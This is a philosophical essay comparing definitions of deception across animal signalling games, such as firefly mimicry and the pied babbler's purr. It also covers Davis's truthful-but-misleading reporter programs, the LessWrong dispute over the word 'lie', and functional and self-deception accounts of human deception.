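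On this approach, a signal's meaning is just the change it makes to probabilities, so it is hard to see how a signal could be false. Davis imagines someone who says "dog" while pointing to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. Perhaps the word means "dog" and the speaker lies one time in five, or perhaps it means "dog with probability 0.8, tree with probability 0.2" and he never lies. If meaning is just a change in probabilities, the second description is the right one.

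### Skyrms's definition

In his 2010 book *Signals*, Skyrms defines deception in two steps. A signal carries misinformation if it does either of two things:

- it lowers the probability of the true state;
- it raises the probability of a false state.

Skyrms defines deception as systematic misinformation that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. In a footnote he suggests calling this "strong deception" and using "weak deception" where the receiver need not lose, though he doesn't think much depends on the choice. Fallis and Lewis read him as measuring each side's gain or loss against what it would have got if the receiver had known the true state.

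The first clause of the definition of misinformation is redundant. Probabilities add up to 1, so a signal that lowers the probability of the true state must raise that of some false one. With only two states, a signal that raises the probability of the false state must also lower that of the true one. With three or more, a signal can raise the probabilities of the true state and a false one together, and the definition then gives some surprising results.

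One of Skyrms's own games shows this. Fallis and Lewis illustrate the game with a simple species whose females are equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. Each female signals her type to a male, who decides where to mate. The table gives the female's payoff and then the male's.

| Female's type | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
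| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females another. A male who receives the first signal faces even odds between the first two types. Land and water are then each worth 5 to him on average and the beach is worth 8, so he chooses the beach. If the female is amphibious, she gets 10 and he gets 8, whereas she would have got 2 and he would have got 10 had he known her type. The signal has also raised the probability of a false state, "terrestrial", from 1/3 to 1/2. By Skyrms's definition, this is deception in the strong form.

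But the signal has also raised the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2. Fallis and Lewis compare it to a shell game with a ball under one of three cups. If you turn over the third cup and find nothing, the probability for each of the other two rises to 1/2. You have learned something, even though the probability of a false state has also risen. Fallis and Lewis also show that Skyrms's clause can count both a change in probabilities and its reversal as misinformation. Suppose the ball is under the first cup. Moving from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) raises the probability that it is under the second cup, which is false, and moving back raises the probability that it is under the third, which is also false.

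Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, also deny that the amphibious female deceives. They say she strategically withholds information. The male acts on the true information that she is either terrestrial or amphibious, and he does better than he could without any signal. Skyrms used a version of this game to argue, against Kant, that universal deception could be stable. But if every signal in that version only rules something out, it contains no deception.

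### The firefly that everyone expects

Davis applies these ideas to the fireflies, which he renames *P. rey* and *P. redator*. In his example, a male prey firefly is exploring a new area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest otherwise. At first, only mates flash.

| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
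| After a flash, when mimics are new | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, once the prey have adapted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When the first mimic flashes, the male responds as if a mate were certain. The probability of the true state, "predator", falls from 1/6 to 0, and she eats him. Skyrms counts this as deception, and so do Fallis and Lewis.

Now suppose that mimicry spreads until every predator flashes, and that the prey evolve to respond to the real odds. Flashes come from the third of areas that contain a mate and the sixth that contain a predator, so a flash comes from a mate with probability 2/3 and from a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the probability of the true state doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. Fallis and Lewis conclude that her flash no longer misleads, and so no longer deceives, though they admit that it *seems* deceptive and are happy to call it sneaky. Skyrms's second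 clause still counts it as deceptive, because the probability of a mate has also risen, from 1/3 to 2/3.

Fallis and Lewis's verdict depends on how many predators use the trick. If a share x of them flash, the probability of a predator after a flash is

(x/6) / (1/3 + x/6) = x / (2 + x)

This exceeds the original 1/6 only when x is more than 2/5. (By squared error, the threshold is about three quarters.) If a quarter of predators flash, a flash lowers the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/9, and it misleads even perfectly adapted prey. So a predator can stop being a deceiver because others of her species have taken up mimicry, even though she behaves exactly as before and still eats the males that come. This is odd if deceiving is something an individual firefly does, but less odd if "deceptive" describes how a signal changes the odds across a whole population.

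Sobel's test, which compares a message with others the sender could have sent, doesn't make the adapted flash deceptive either. The predator's obvious alternative is to stay dark. But if every predator flashes, a male who sees no flash will be certain that nothing is there, which is less accurate than what he believes after a flash.

A reader of Davis's post suggested looking at what the male stands to gain. Suppose that approaching a mate is worth 10 to him, approaching a predator −12, and approaching nothing −1. Before any flash, approaching is worth about 0.8 on average. After a flash, it is worth about 2.7. If the flash came from a predator, approaching is actually worth −12, so the flash has made his estimate of that value less accurate, even though it has rightly raised the probability he gives to a predator. The increase in value also explains why the predator copies the mating flash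 and not some other pattern. If meeting a predator were worth −30, a flash would lower the value of approaching from about −2.2 to −3.3, and males would do best to stay away. The drawback of this account is that a signal could mislead one receiver and not another with identical information, because their payoffs differ.

### Benefits to the sender and harm to the receiver

Fallis and Lewis accept that deceptive signals are misleading signals that benefit the sender, but they reject Skyrms's way of measuring the benefit. In one of their games, an amphibious female can send a misleading signal that earns her 4. She would get nothing if the male knew her type, so by Skyrms's comparison she benefits. But she could earn 12 with a different signal that misleads no one, and the signals she actually sends earn her 4.5 on average. In the standard model of evolution that they use, a signal becomes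 more common only if it earns more than that average, so the misleading signal will die out like any other mistake.

In another game the comparison fails in the opposite direction. The females have only two signals for three types, and an amphibious female who shares the aquatic signal earns 2. If she sometimes passes herself off as terrestrial she earns 5, so natural selection favours doing it more. But she would have earned 10 if the male had known her type, so by Skyrms's test she does not benefit and there is no deception. Fallis and Lewis prefer to look for anything that sustains the misleading signal, such as an equilibrium or selection in its favour. They acknowledge that they don't have exact conditions for this.

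They also see no need for receiver detriment, the condition that responding to the signal makes the receiver worse off. It would exclude white lies, and it doesn't help explain why senders send misleading signals. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper do require it. They define deception in terms of a signal that produces the same response in several circumstances. The response usually benefits receivers, and the signal is deceptive when the response benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Birch suggests they need the condition because any mutually useful signal that covers two different states would otherwise be deceptive.

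### False signals, misuse and function

One could require that a deceptive signal be false instead of requiring that it harm the receiver, but then one has to say what the signal means. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki require that the receiver's response benefit the sender, that it be appropriate if the signal means X, and that X not be the case. Birch objects that these conditions are far too easy to satisfy. Fleeing from an alarm call, for example, would be appropriate if the call meant "a 4x4 full of poachers is coming", and usually there is no such vehicle.

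Shea and colleagues define a signal's meaning by what sustains the signalling. Roughly, a signal's "functional content" includes any state in which the receiver's response leaves both parties better off than they would be without signalling. A vervet monkey's snake call means "snake", even if most such calls are false alarms, because responding to it benefits both caller and receiver when there is a snake. By the same reasoning, the firefly's flash means "mate" even when a third of flashes come from predators, so a predator's flash is false.

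They illustrate deception with a mating game in which a quarter of males are of high quality. High-quality males always give a costly display, and at the equilibrium a third of low-quality males give it too, so half of the males that display are of high quality. Females gain 2 by mating with a high-quality male, nothing by mating with a low-quality one, and 1 by refusing. They are therefore indifferent between accepting and refusing a male that displays, and they accept half the time. For a low-quality male, mating is worth 1 more than not mating and the display costs 1/2, so his average gain from displaying is zero. The display means "high quality", so a low-quality male who gives it deceives the female if she accepts him and only attempts to deceive her if she refuses. Fallis and Lewis agree that this is deception, since the display lowers the probability that he is of low quality from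 3/4 to 1/2.

Shea and colleagues require false content, sender benefit and receiver harm. Birch finds the harm requirement puzzling, since the usual reason for including it is to avoid having to say what a signal means. One of their own examples suggests why Shea and colleagues might need it. Two animals with identical interests have three states to communicate and only two signals. Their best strategy is to use the first signal for both state 1 and state 2. But in state 2 the response earns them 4 each, which is no more than they could get without signalling, so the signal's functional content is "state 1" alone. The signal is therefore false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, even though both animals are doing their best for each other.

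Gregory McWhirter replaces misinformation with misuse, which occurs when one sender uses a signal differently from the average sender. A predator's flash counts as misuse even after the prey have adapted, provided that predators are treated as a separate type of sender. The probability of a predator is 1/3 given a flash from the population as a whole, but 1 given a flash from a predator. Misuse can be harmless, as when a sender departs from the average in a way that conveys more information, so McWhirter also requires that the sender benefit and the receiver be harmed. Fallis and Lewis reply that a whole population may use the same misleading strategy, in which case no sender is misusing the signal.

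Artiga and Paternotte drop costs and benefits from the definition. They hold that something is deceptive if its function is to cause a misinformative state, where a thing's function is the effect for which selection has recently favoured it. This covers deception that harms nobody, and deception without signals. Passion flowers, for example, carry structures that look like butterfly eggs, which butterflies avoid. Many biologists wouldn't call these structures signals, because the butterflies' avoidance did not evolve as a response to the plant. *Deception as Mimicry* likewise argues that relying on signalling games has led to some unsuitable definitions. But Birch points out that if "misinformative" has Skyrms's sense, the two animals with too few signals count as deceiving each other. Their shared signal raises the probability of a false state, and its function is to produce that mixed state.

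### Exploitation and the babbler's purr

Birch's own definition is about why the receiver responds. A signal S, sent in state X, is deceptive if and only if:

1. sending S in X produces some behaviour B in the receiver;
2. it does so not because B benefits receivers in X, but because B benefits them in some other state, and S makes that other state more probable;
3. sending S in X is part of a strategy;
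4. selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from receivers doing B in X.

Male fireflies approach a predator's flash because approaching benefits them when the flash comes from a mate. Approaching a predator has never benefited them, so the flash exploits them, however it changes the probabilities. An honest signal that covers two states passes Birch's test because the response is advantageous in both. The test is harder to apply when the advantage is slight. In the game with too few signals, the shared response earns 4 in state 2, where a different response would have earned 6. Whether the shared response benefits the receiver in that state depends on whether we compare 4 with 6 or with what the receiver would get without signals.

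The four conditions don't require the receiver to lose or the sender to gain. Birch wants to allow for an animal counterpart of the white lie, and he has found one likely case in the southern pied babbler, a bird that lives in family groups in the Kalahari. Adults make a purring call when they bring food to the nest. By 14 days old, nestlings have learned to connect the call with food, and they beg when they hear it. They beg more readily when they haven't eaten recently, and they learn the connection sooner if researchers play recordings of the call whenever an adult brings food.

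After the young leave the nest, adults also purr when they have no food. They purr while moving between feeding sites, when the call might still loosely mean "food here". They also purr in the minutes after an alarm call, and the fledglings then move towards the adult and away from the predator. On Birch's account, the fledglings come because coming has brought them food, not because it has saved them from predators. The adults' strategy presumably persists because it does save the fledglings. The signal is therefore deceptive even though it benefits the receiver. It would also be altruistic if calling near a predator lowered the adult's lifetime fitness, but nobody has established whether it does.

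The second condition may not hold. Fledglings that come when called after an alarm are more likely to survive and breed, so selection could come to favour responding to the purr partly because of predators. The benefit in the actual state would then help to explain the response. Birch has to assume that this hasn't happened. The evidence about hunger comes from nestlings, so it would help to know whether well-fed fledglings are slower to come after an alarm. If they come just as fast, food is probably not the whole explanation.

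Birch knows of no other convincing example. He thinks cases may be rare because the sender has to know better than the receiver what is good for the receiver, which is likely mainly between adults and young. But he also thinks definitions requiring harm have discouraged biologists from looking. The researchers who described the purr call never used the word "deception" in print.

The table applies the definitions to three cases, including some that their authors did not discuss.

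| Definition | What it requires | Firefly, once all predators flash and the prey have adapted | One signal for two states, for lack of more signals | Purr call after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard Smith and Harper | A response that usually benefits receivers here benefits the sender at the receiver's expense | Yes | No | No |
| Searcy and Nowicki | The response benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, and X is false | Yes | Yes, read literally | Yes, if helping relatives counts as a benefit |
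| Skyrms | Systematic misinformation that benefits the sender and, in the strong form, costs the receiver | Yes | No | Weak form at most |
| McWhirter | Misuse that benefits the sender and costs the receiver | Yes, if predators are a separate type of sender | No | No |
| Shea and colleagues | False functional content, sender benefit and receiver harm | Yes | No | No |
| Fallis and Lewis | Less accurate probabilities, and a benefit that keeps the signal going | No | No | Yes, if the fledglings expect food |
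| Artiga and Paternotte | The function of causing a misinformative state | Yes | Yes, if "misinformative" has Skyrms's sense | Yes |
| Birch | The sender's strategy exploits a response that exists because of its benefits in another state | Yes | No | Yes |

All eight definitions are meant to capture what is deceptive about animals like the firefly, but they disagree even about her, most sharply over timing. Fallis and Lewis count the first mimic as a deceiver, but not her descendants once all of them flash and the prey have adapted. Shea and colleagues count the descendants, but their definition doesn't strictly cover the first mimic, because signals have functional content only at an equilibrium and her arrival has disturbed the old one.

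### Deception in a fair arrangement

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez argues that theorists look too closely at single signals. He says they should look instead at the whole arrangement that connects states of the world to the receiver's acts, because that is what matters to both sides. He returns to Skyrms's mating game and looks for arrangements that are fair to both sexes.

At one extreme, every terrestrial or amphibious female gets the beach, and females average 10 while males average about 8.7. At the other extreme, males always get their preferred place, and males average 10 while females average about 4.7. A compromise halfway between them gives females about 7.3 and males about 9.3. Three signals are enough to achieve it:

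- terrestrial females send signal 1 30% of the time and signal 3 the rest;
- amphibious females send signal 2 70% of the time and signal 3 the rest;
- aquatic females always send signal 2.

Males respond to signal 1 by going to the land, to signal 2 by going to the water, and to signal 3 by going to the beach.

Signal 3 comes from a terrestrial female 70% of the time. When an amphibious female sends it, the male's probability for her true type falls from 1/3 to 0.3. Her payoff is 10 instead of 2, and the male's is 8 instead of 10. This is strong deception by Skyrms's definition. Fallis and Lewis's stricter test gives the same result, because the signal makes the male's probabilities less accurate on all the standard measures. Yet a team trying to be fair to both sexes might have designed this arrangement.

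Martínez doesn't reject Skyrms's definition on these grounds, but he objects to calling such arrangements manipulation. He adds that if the females are manipulating the males at the extreme the females prefer, the males must be manipulating the females at the other. This seems right, but it doesn't make the arrangements any less deceptive, since even a fair poker game can include bluffs.

Everyone could get the same outcome on average without any misleading signals. Each type of female could announce herself truthfully, and males could take terrestrial females to the beach 70% of the time and amphibious ones 30% of the time. So whether an arrangement is fair is a separate question from whether its signals mislead, and we can't tell whether they mislead just from knowing what each side gets.

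The example also shows only a limited amount about animals. The compromise is not an equilibrium, since an amphibious female would do better by sending signal 3 every time. Martínez notes that only the two extremes are equilibria. Unless something held the females to the compromise, evolution would tend to undo it.

### No neat, unitary concept

Some theorists would still call some signals false while accepting that the adapted prey have the odds right. Davis takes one way of doing this from Skyrms and the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett, who tie a signal's meaning to the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. A male and a real mate both gain when he finds her, so the flash is a mating signal and is false when used as a lure, even though "two thirds mating, one third luring" describes its information better. On this view, deception depends on honest signalling, which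 gives the signal its meaning.

O'Connor (2020), in *Games in the Philosophy of Biology*, is less hopeful about finding a single definition. In a passage quoted by Davis, she observes that people generally base their judgements of what is deceptive on human behaviour, and suggests that there may be "no neat, unitary concept underlying these judgments". If so, we should expect the disagreements in the table. In a typical human lie, the hearer becomes less accurate, the message is false, the liar gains, the hearer loses, and the liar says it because of how the hearer will respond. People rarely need to decide which of these features makes it deception. In animal signals and signalling games, some of the features can occur without the others, and the definitions then disagree because each depends on a different feature.

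The disagreements don't prove this suggestion. Some of the definitions may be wrong, as Fallis and Lewis think Skyrms's is. Birch's definition gives what he considers the right answer in all three cases in the table, but he chose its conditions to help biologists find and explain behaviour, and he doesn't claim that they capture what people mean when they call Pavel a deceiver.

Davis doesn't much mind how the dispute about the word "deception" ends. He wants to understand how communication builds accurate shared pictures of the world and how it corrupts them, even if that means revising or splitting ordinary concepts. He thinks the adapted predator's signalling is optimised for making those pictures inaccurate, whether we call her deceptive or merely sneaky. Strictly, though, selection favours whatever brings males within reach, and it favours inaccuracy only where that helps. Once the prey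 have adapted, a male can know the exact odds of meeting a predator and still do best, on average, by flying towards the flash.

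## People who mislead systematically without meaning to

A predatory firefly gets her meal whether or not she knows she is misleading a male, and people can be in a similar position. A salesman may believe everything he tells his customers, yet his mistakes all make the product look better than it is, because those are the mistakes that earn him commission. Unlike Pavel, who knows that Trofim is wrong, the salesman doesn't know that his customers are wrong. But he isn't much like Steffi either, whose error about Friday gained her nothing and could as easily have gone the other way.

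### True reports that add up to a false picture

In *Algorithms of Deception*, Davis builds speakers of this kind from a few lines of code. One program draws numbers from 1 to 4 at random, with 4 the rarest. A second program, Reporter, receives the numbers and produces a list of reports. A third, Audience, receives only the list and estimates how common each number is. Davis ran 100,000 draws through each of four versions of Reporter.

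One version reports every number, and Audience's estimates are almost exactly right. Another reports "4" whatever the number is, so most of its reports are false, and Audience concludes that every number is a 4. The other two never report anything false. The selective reporter passes on every 4 but only a fifth of the other numbers, chosen at random. The merging reporter passes on every number but labels both 1s and 4s "1 or 4", and Audience counts each of these reports as half a 1 and half a 4.

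| Number | True share | Estimate from the full reporter | Estimate from the selective reporter | Estimate from the merging reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.0% | 39.7% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 25.0% | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 18.75% | 18.7% | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 6.2% | 25.2% | 28.1% |

Both truthful reporters make 4s look at least four times as common as they are. The selective reporter does this by leaving numbers out. On average, it correctly passes on about 25,000 of the 100,000 numbers, and 6,250 of those are 4s.

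A reader of the post commented, correctly, that merging categories is a form of selective reporting, since both supply only part of the evidence. They differ in how well Audience could correct for them. If Audience knew the selective reporter's rule, it could undo the damage by counting every 1, 2 and 3 five times. Knowing the merging reporter's rule would help much less, because Audience still couldn't tell how many of the "1 or 4" reports were 1s, and could learn only that 1s and 4s together make up about 56% of the total. But merging is easier to notice, because anyone who reads "1 or 4" can see that something is missing, while the selective reporter's list looks complete to anyone who doesn't know how many numbers there were.

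Davis then imagines the programs as people. Audience has planned her life's work around how often 4s will turn up, and Reporter happens to sell a good that her plans require in proportion. The 4s don't turn up, her work is ruined, and she accuses him of lying. The selective reporter answers that every outcome he reported was real. The merging reporter answers that he reported everything he saw and can define words as he likes. Davis stipulates that both are perfectly sincere. (He does give the merging reporter a revealing slip, though. The man starts to say "four" and corrects himself, which suggests that he can tell 4s from 1s perfectly well.)

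Neither man deceives Audience on the traditional definition, but both do on Davis's, which requires only that the reports systematically make her predictions worse. But error can be systematic without a motive. To save space, a factory might log every faulty item but only one in five sound ones, which is the same rule the selective reporter follows. Someone who took the log for a complete record would badly overestimate the fault rate, yet few people would say that the factory had deceived her. Davis's reporter is suspicious because he profits from the error, but his profits are mentioned only in the story and aren't represented in the code.

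Another reader suggested that before relying on a reporter, Audience could ask him whether he thinks she can work out the frequency of 4s from his reports. If he says yes, he is either lying or too incompetent to rely on, and she should look for another source either way. This only helps if she thinks to ask.

### The dispute over "lie"

Davis's post belongs to a long argument on LessWrong and related blogs about what to call such people. In 2019 Jessica Taylor wrote that predictions of human-level AI within twenty years were inflated because making them brought in money and influence. She called this a scam and said the public was being duped into believing a lie, though she added that most of those involved were not consciously lying. Scott Alexander, of the blog Slate Star Codex, replied in *Against Lie Inflation* that "lie" should be kept for statements the speaker knows to be false.

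Alexander argued that everyone is biased to some degree, so if biased reasoning counts as lying, "Kevin lied" tells us almost nothing about Kevin. Prospect's *We shouldn't overuse the term liar* makes the same complaint about British politics, arguing that if everyone who is wrong is a liar, we lose the vocabulary for exceptional wrongdoing. For example, when the Lord Chancellor, Dominic Raab, wrote that barristers were threatening to strike against a process the government was bound to follow, the Criminal Bar Association replied, "This is a lie."

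Davis agreed that a useful word has to exclude something, but denied that Taylor had called everything a lie. A wide sense of "lie" can still exclude simple mistakes. Someone who says that 57 is prime will normally take it back once a friend divides it by 3, whereas a person with a stake in the claim tends to keep defending it. *On Lies and Liars* adopts such a sense, in which a liar is someone who predictably makes people more wrong over time, whether or not each statement is technically true.

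So the wide sense of deception is meaningful, but it leaves out whether the speaker knows the truth. A liar in the narrow sense knows the truth and is withholding it, so a threat or a good cross-examination may get it out of him. A sincere reporter has nothing to confess, so his audience would do better to ask for his raw data.

Alexander also expected a wide sense of "lie" to make everyone angrier. People will listen to a suggestion that they might be biased, but they become defensive and stop listening when accused of lying. Davis called this an appeal to consequences. If a man's statements leave those who trust him worse at predicting what will happen, his feelings about the word can't make the statements any less misleading. Alexander replied that people make definitions, and that consequences are a good basis for making them. Someone designing a programming language, for example, should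 consider whether users will forget the semicolons.

Davis accepted the semicolon example but objected to redefining words to avoid consequences such as distress. He illustrated this with the word "danger". The fear that a warning would cause might be a reason to keep quiet about a danger, but it isn't a reason to redefine "danger" so that the thing no longer counts, because people would then lose the means to describe what threatens them. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't refute Alexander's point about anger. If people stop listening when they hear "liar", the word is failing as a means of communication, which is the same sort of consequence as the forgotten semicolons.

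Each side also argued that the other's definition could be abused. Alexander feared that accusers would prove that someone had "lied" in the wide sense and then demand the punishment that goes with the narrow one. Davis answered that the narrow definition lets a real liar pass off what he did as an ordinary human failing. He quoted Ruby Bloom's account of a workplace where staff told clients that the company already had features it didn't have, and seemed to persuade themselves that this wasn't lying. Alexander couldn't see the relevance, and he had a point, because those staff were lying even in the narrow sense.

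The phrase "everybody knows", which *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* discusses, is harder to classify under the narrow sense. Saying that everybody knows something can create a false impression of agreement, or silence someone who was about to tell those who don't know. If challenged, the speaker can always say he meant most people. Calling this a lie feels odd, even when it leaves the audience with a false belief that suits the speaker.

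How people already use the word "lie" doesn't clearly favour Alexander. One commenter pointed to a 2014 essay in which Alexander called it a lie when a politician said that his opponent voted with President Obama's economic policies 97% of the time. The figure covered votes of all kinds, but Alexander couldn't have known whether anyone had knowingly distorted the figure or had just failed to check a convenient number. Davis suspects that many so-called lies are like this. He compares "lie" to "zaxlebax", a word that the philosopher Roderick Long invented and defined as "a metallic sphere, like the Washington Monument". The monument is neither metallic nor a sphere, so the definition and the example pick out different things. If most so-called lies are convenient claims that nobody checked, "lie" has the same defect. But Davis doesn't try to show that they are, and Alexander pointed out that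 guilty people who say they are innocent generally know that they are guilty.

Another participant described cases that fall between the two. Suppose that someone running late says he will arrive in 10 minutes, and it takes him 20. He may have answered without thinking, though he would have said "20" at once if nothing had depended on it. Or he may have believed he would take 10 minutes, and would have noticed his wishful thinking only if he had gone back over the estimate. Or he may have estimated carefully and been unlucky. The participant thought that most people would call only the first of these a lie. If so, people already count some falsehoods as lies even though the speaker wasn't conscious of telling them, but they don't count most motivated reasoning, including the selective reporter's.

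Taylor's main argument was about incentives. If we blame people only for conscious deceit, she said, those who can conveniently forget things or avoid examining their own motives will be able to deceive freely. She imagined a man who sells a useless cure, has enough information to know that it is useless, and tells the court that he wasn't conscious of this. She thought no serious court would accept the excuse. Under *Derry v Peek*, an English court would have to accept it if it found that he honestly believed in the cure. In the United States, the False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the government, covers people who deliberately avoid knowing the truth or recklessly disregard it.

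Wei Dai, another participant, replied that blaming unconscious deceit *less* doesn't mean not blaming it at all. He gave several reasons for the lighter treatment:

- someone who lies consciously can put more planning into it and do more damage;
- he endorses what he is doing, whereas a private word may be enough to stop someone who hadn't noticed;
- conscious lies tend to be harder to detect, which is a standard reason for a heavier penalty;
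- unconscious deceit is hard to tell from honest error, so punishing it will make many people feel unfairly treated, some of them rightly.

Taylor accepted the first. On the second, she said that people who have been told once that they are fooling themselves almost always carry on. On the third, she argued the opposite, because conscious liars often look nervous and sincere people don't. On the last, she thought that no court or moderator could reliably find the boundary between conscious and unconscious, so it was no use for deciding whom to punish. Neither of them offered any data. Taylor's answer to the last point also counts against her own position, since a moderator who can't find that boundary will also have trouble telling a motivated error from an innocent one.

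In the same exchange, Taylor, to her credit, applied the wide sense to a remark of her own. She had overstated her case by implying that unconscious deceivers would escape all blame. Wei Dai suggested that she might have had an unconscious motive for doing so, and asked whether that would count as lying. She agreed about the motive, called the remark hyperbole, and said she was weakly inclined to think it *was* a lie. Another participant was alarmed by the idea of people freely suggesting such motives, because this would favour whoever was better at pointing out other people's biases over whoever was right.

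The incentive argument identifies a real gap. Davis notes that motivated reasoning, unlike a simple mistake, responds to incentives, including the prospect of blame. If so, penalising it should reduce it, and exempting it should encourage people not to look too closely at what they are saying. This is a reason to hold people responsible for convenient errors, but it doesn't require calling the errors lies. One participant proposed asking whether a speaker had been demonstrably negligent, which anyone can investigate without guessing what the speaker was conscious of. Davis usually prefers "misleading" or "distorted" where intent is hard to establish. A third term for the middle case could preserve Alexander's distinction while still allowing the penalties Taylor wants.

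The right response also depends on how common the problem is. Hoffman (2019), in *Alarm fatigue vs systematic critique*, argues that the alarm "this person is blatantly lying" is suited to finding a rare bad actor. When motivated reasoning spreads from person to person, he thinks the alarm should be about procedures or concepts, because people are treating unreliable sources as reliable. Often the same people will say in another setting that everybody knows not to trust those sources. If half the suppliers in a trade report selectively, exposing one of them will help Audience less than requiring every supplier to state how many numbers it left out.

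### Function in place of intention

In Krstić's functional analysis of human deception, a person deceives if the function of her behaviour is to mislead and someone is misled partly because of this. Krstić calls such behaviour deceptive, and calls the person deceitful only if she also intends to mislead. "Deceptive" can therefore describe the middle case regardless of what anyone was conscious of.

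He takes his account of function from the philosopher Justin Garson, who holds that a thing's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it multiply or persist better than its rivals. Zebras have stripes because striped zebras suffered less from biting flies and left more offspring, so the function of the stripes is to deter flies. Including persistence extends the theory to things without offspring, such as brain connections that survive because they were rewarded. Garson also says that a thing's function is the most immediate of its useful effects. The heart's function is therefore to beat, and blood circulation is a result of that.

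Krstić applies this to the western hog-nosed snake, which pretends to be dead when a predator threatens it. The snake does this because it results in being left alone, but the pretence is deception because its function is to mislead the predator. If it also fools a passing animal that had no wish to eat the snake, that is still deception, because the behaviour's function is to mislead.

People can seek a result without knowing that they get it by misleading others. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils, which people thought beautiful. According to research that Krstić cites, people's pupils grow largest when they look at someone who arouses them, and this may be why men find large pupils attractive in women. If so, belladonna worked by giving a false impression of arousal. The women couldn't have known this and wanted only to look beautiful, much as the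 firefly "wants" only her prey to come down.

Honest mistakes such as Steffi's don't have the function of misleading, since people keep telling one another what they believe because doing so is generally useful. Nor does the factory's rule of logging one sound item in five, which persists because it saves space. But suppose the factory also sells repair contracts, a high fault rate helps to sell them, and the managers keep whatever practices go with good sales. The rule will then persist partly because it misleads customers, even if nobody has noticed and the log entries are the same. So we can't tell whether Davis's selective reporter is deceptive in this sense by reading his code, because that depends on what keeps him reporting that way.

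New tricks are a problem for the analysis. If a function depends on a history of success, a trick has no function the first time someone tries it, yet Krstić counts everyone who intends to mislead as deceptive. He could say that the intention itself supplies the function, which would give intention back some of its importance. Or he could say that Pavel's remark belongs to an older type of behaviour that does have a history. But the remark belongs to many types, and the theory needs some way to choose between those that have the function of misleading, such as "saying things to make people wrong", and those that don't, such as "telling people where you are going".

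The rule about nearest effects also raises a problem. Belladonna's nearest useful effect is to enlarge the pupils, as the heart's is to beat, so under this rule misleading people is only a result of that effect. Krstić replies that in ordinary contexts looking different is signalling that one is different. That is plausible for a middle-aged television presenter who wears make-up to look younger, because viewers may misjudge his age. It is less plausible for the Venetian women, whose admirers may have liked large pupils without forming any belief about arousal. If so, the belladonna worked on the admirers as the pine scent works on Cohen's house buyers.

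Krstić also considers a job candidate who follows the advice not to be himself at interviews and plays the part of a calm, accomplished professional. The candidate only wants the job, but he gets it by misleading the committee. One objection is that everyone knows interviews are performances, so nobody is fooled. Krstić answers that people can be misled even when they expect tricks, as poker players are by a double bluff. Another objection is that the candidate must realise what he is doing and so intends it at least obliquely, like Carl when he says yes to Alison. Krstić accepts this for some candidates but denies it for others, who never think about how their performance works.

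He admits that his argument may look circular, since he uses the cases to support the theory and the theory to classify the cases. His defence is that the leading theories of animal deception, including Birch's, would also count the cases as deception. This doesn't help much against someone who holds the traditional definition, because biologists developed those theories for animals that probably intend nothing, and the dispute is about whether human deception should be judged in the same way.

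An advantage of the analysis is that "deceptive" no longer has to be an accusation. Krstić thinks that the Venetian women were probably blameless, because nobody could have expected them to know, and he concludes from such cases that deception is sometimes not wrong at all. Someone could therefore call the selective reporter deceptive without deciding whether he deserves punishment, which might have calmed the argument on LessWrong. The disadvantage is that applying the word requires more evidence. Showing that a single statement was false, or that the speaker gained from it, doesn't establish that he makes such statements *because* they mislead.

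### Deceiving oneself

Davis stipulates that his reporters are sincere. They may fail to notice that they are so consistently wrong in their own favour because they have deceived themselves. The economist Robin Hanson thinks such self-deception is very common, and one of Davis's readers summed up the idea as "sincerity is selected for". A salesman who believes his own pitch, for example, won't give himself away because he has nothing to hide.

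On the traditional definition, though, self-deception hardly seems possible. Beth, who wants to believe that she was her father's favourite, would have to hold the two contradictory beliefs that Sakama and colleagues' logic rules out. She would also have to know about her plan to carry it out, but the plan would work only if she didn't know about it. Pavel's trick would fail in the same way if he had to explain it to Trofim first.

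Mele avoids both problems by dropping the intention to deceive. Beth intentionally looks at the photographs and dwells on happy memories, but not in order to deceive herself. Her wish makes the favourable evidence more vivid and easier to recall, and she ends up with a belief that her evidence as a whole doesn't support. She need never have believed the truth, so she doesn't have to hold two contradictory beliefs. She also isn't trying to fool herself, so she has no plan to hide from herself. Annette Barnes and Richard Holton take a similar view. Mele's account also fits the experiments on Beth's case, in which most people didn't require intention for self-deception.

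Separating two senses of "deceive" removes the paradox. Pavel deceives Trofim in the traditional sense, and Beth deceives herself in the dictionary's sense. The contradiction appears only when we apply the traditional sense to Beth. Splitting succeeds here, but the dictionary's sense alone would have worked just as well, since it also covers Pavel and makes neither case puzzling. If people like Beth really do deceive themselves, the paradox shows that the traditional definition can't be the only correct one, but it doesn't show how many others we need.

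Philosophers who think self-deception must be intentional reply that Mele is describing something else. If Beth's false belief is an unforeseen by-product of looking at photographs, she has made a biased mistake, and calling it deception is like saying that Steffi deceived Paul about Friday. These philosophers try to avoid the paradox in other ways. Donald Davidson, for example, suggested that the mind can be divided into parts that keep the two beliefs separate. Krstić doubts that this works, because Beth's belief that she wasn't the favourite is supposed to make her set about believing that she was, and the two beliefs can't be kept separate if one produces the other.

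Others describe self-deception as happening over time. A forgetful woman who dreads a meeting could write the wrong date in her diary, trusting that she will later read and believe it. She deceives herself intentionally, without ever believing both dates at once. This shows that intentional self-deception is possible, but it isn't much like Beth's case, since Beth doesn't rely on forgetting that she tricked herself.

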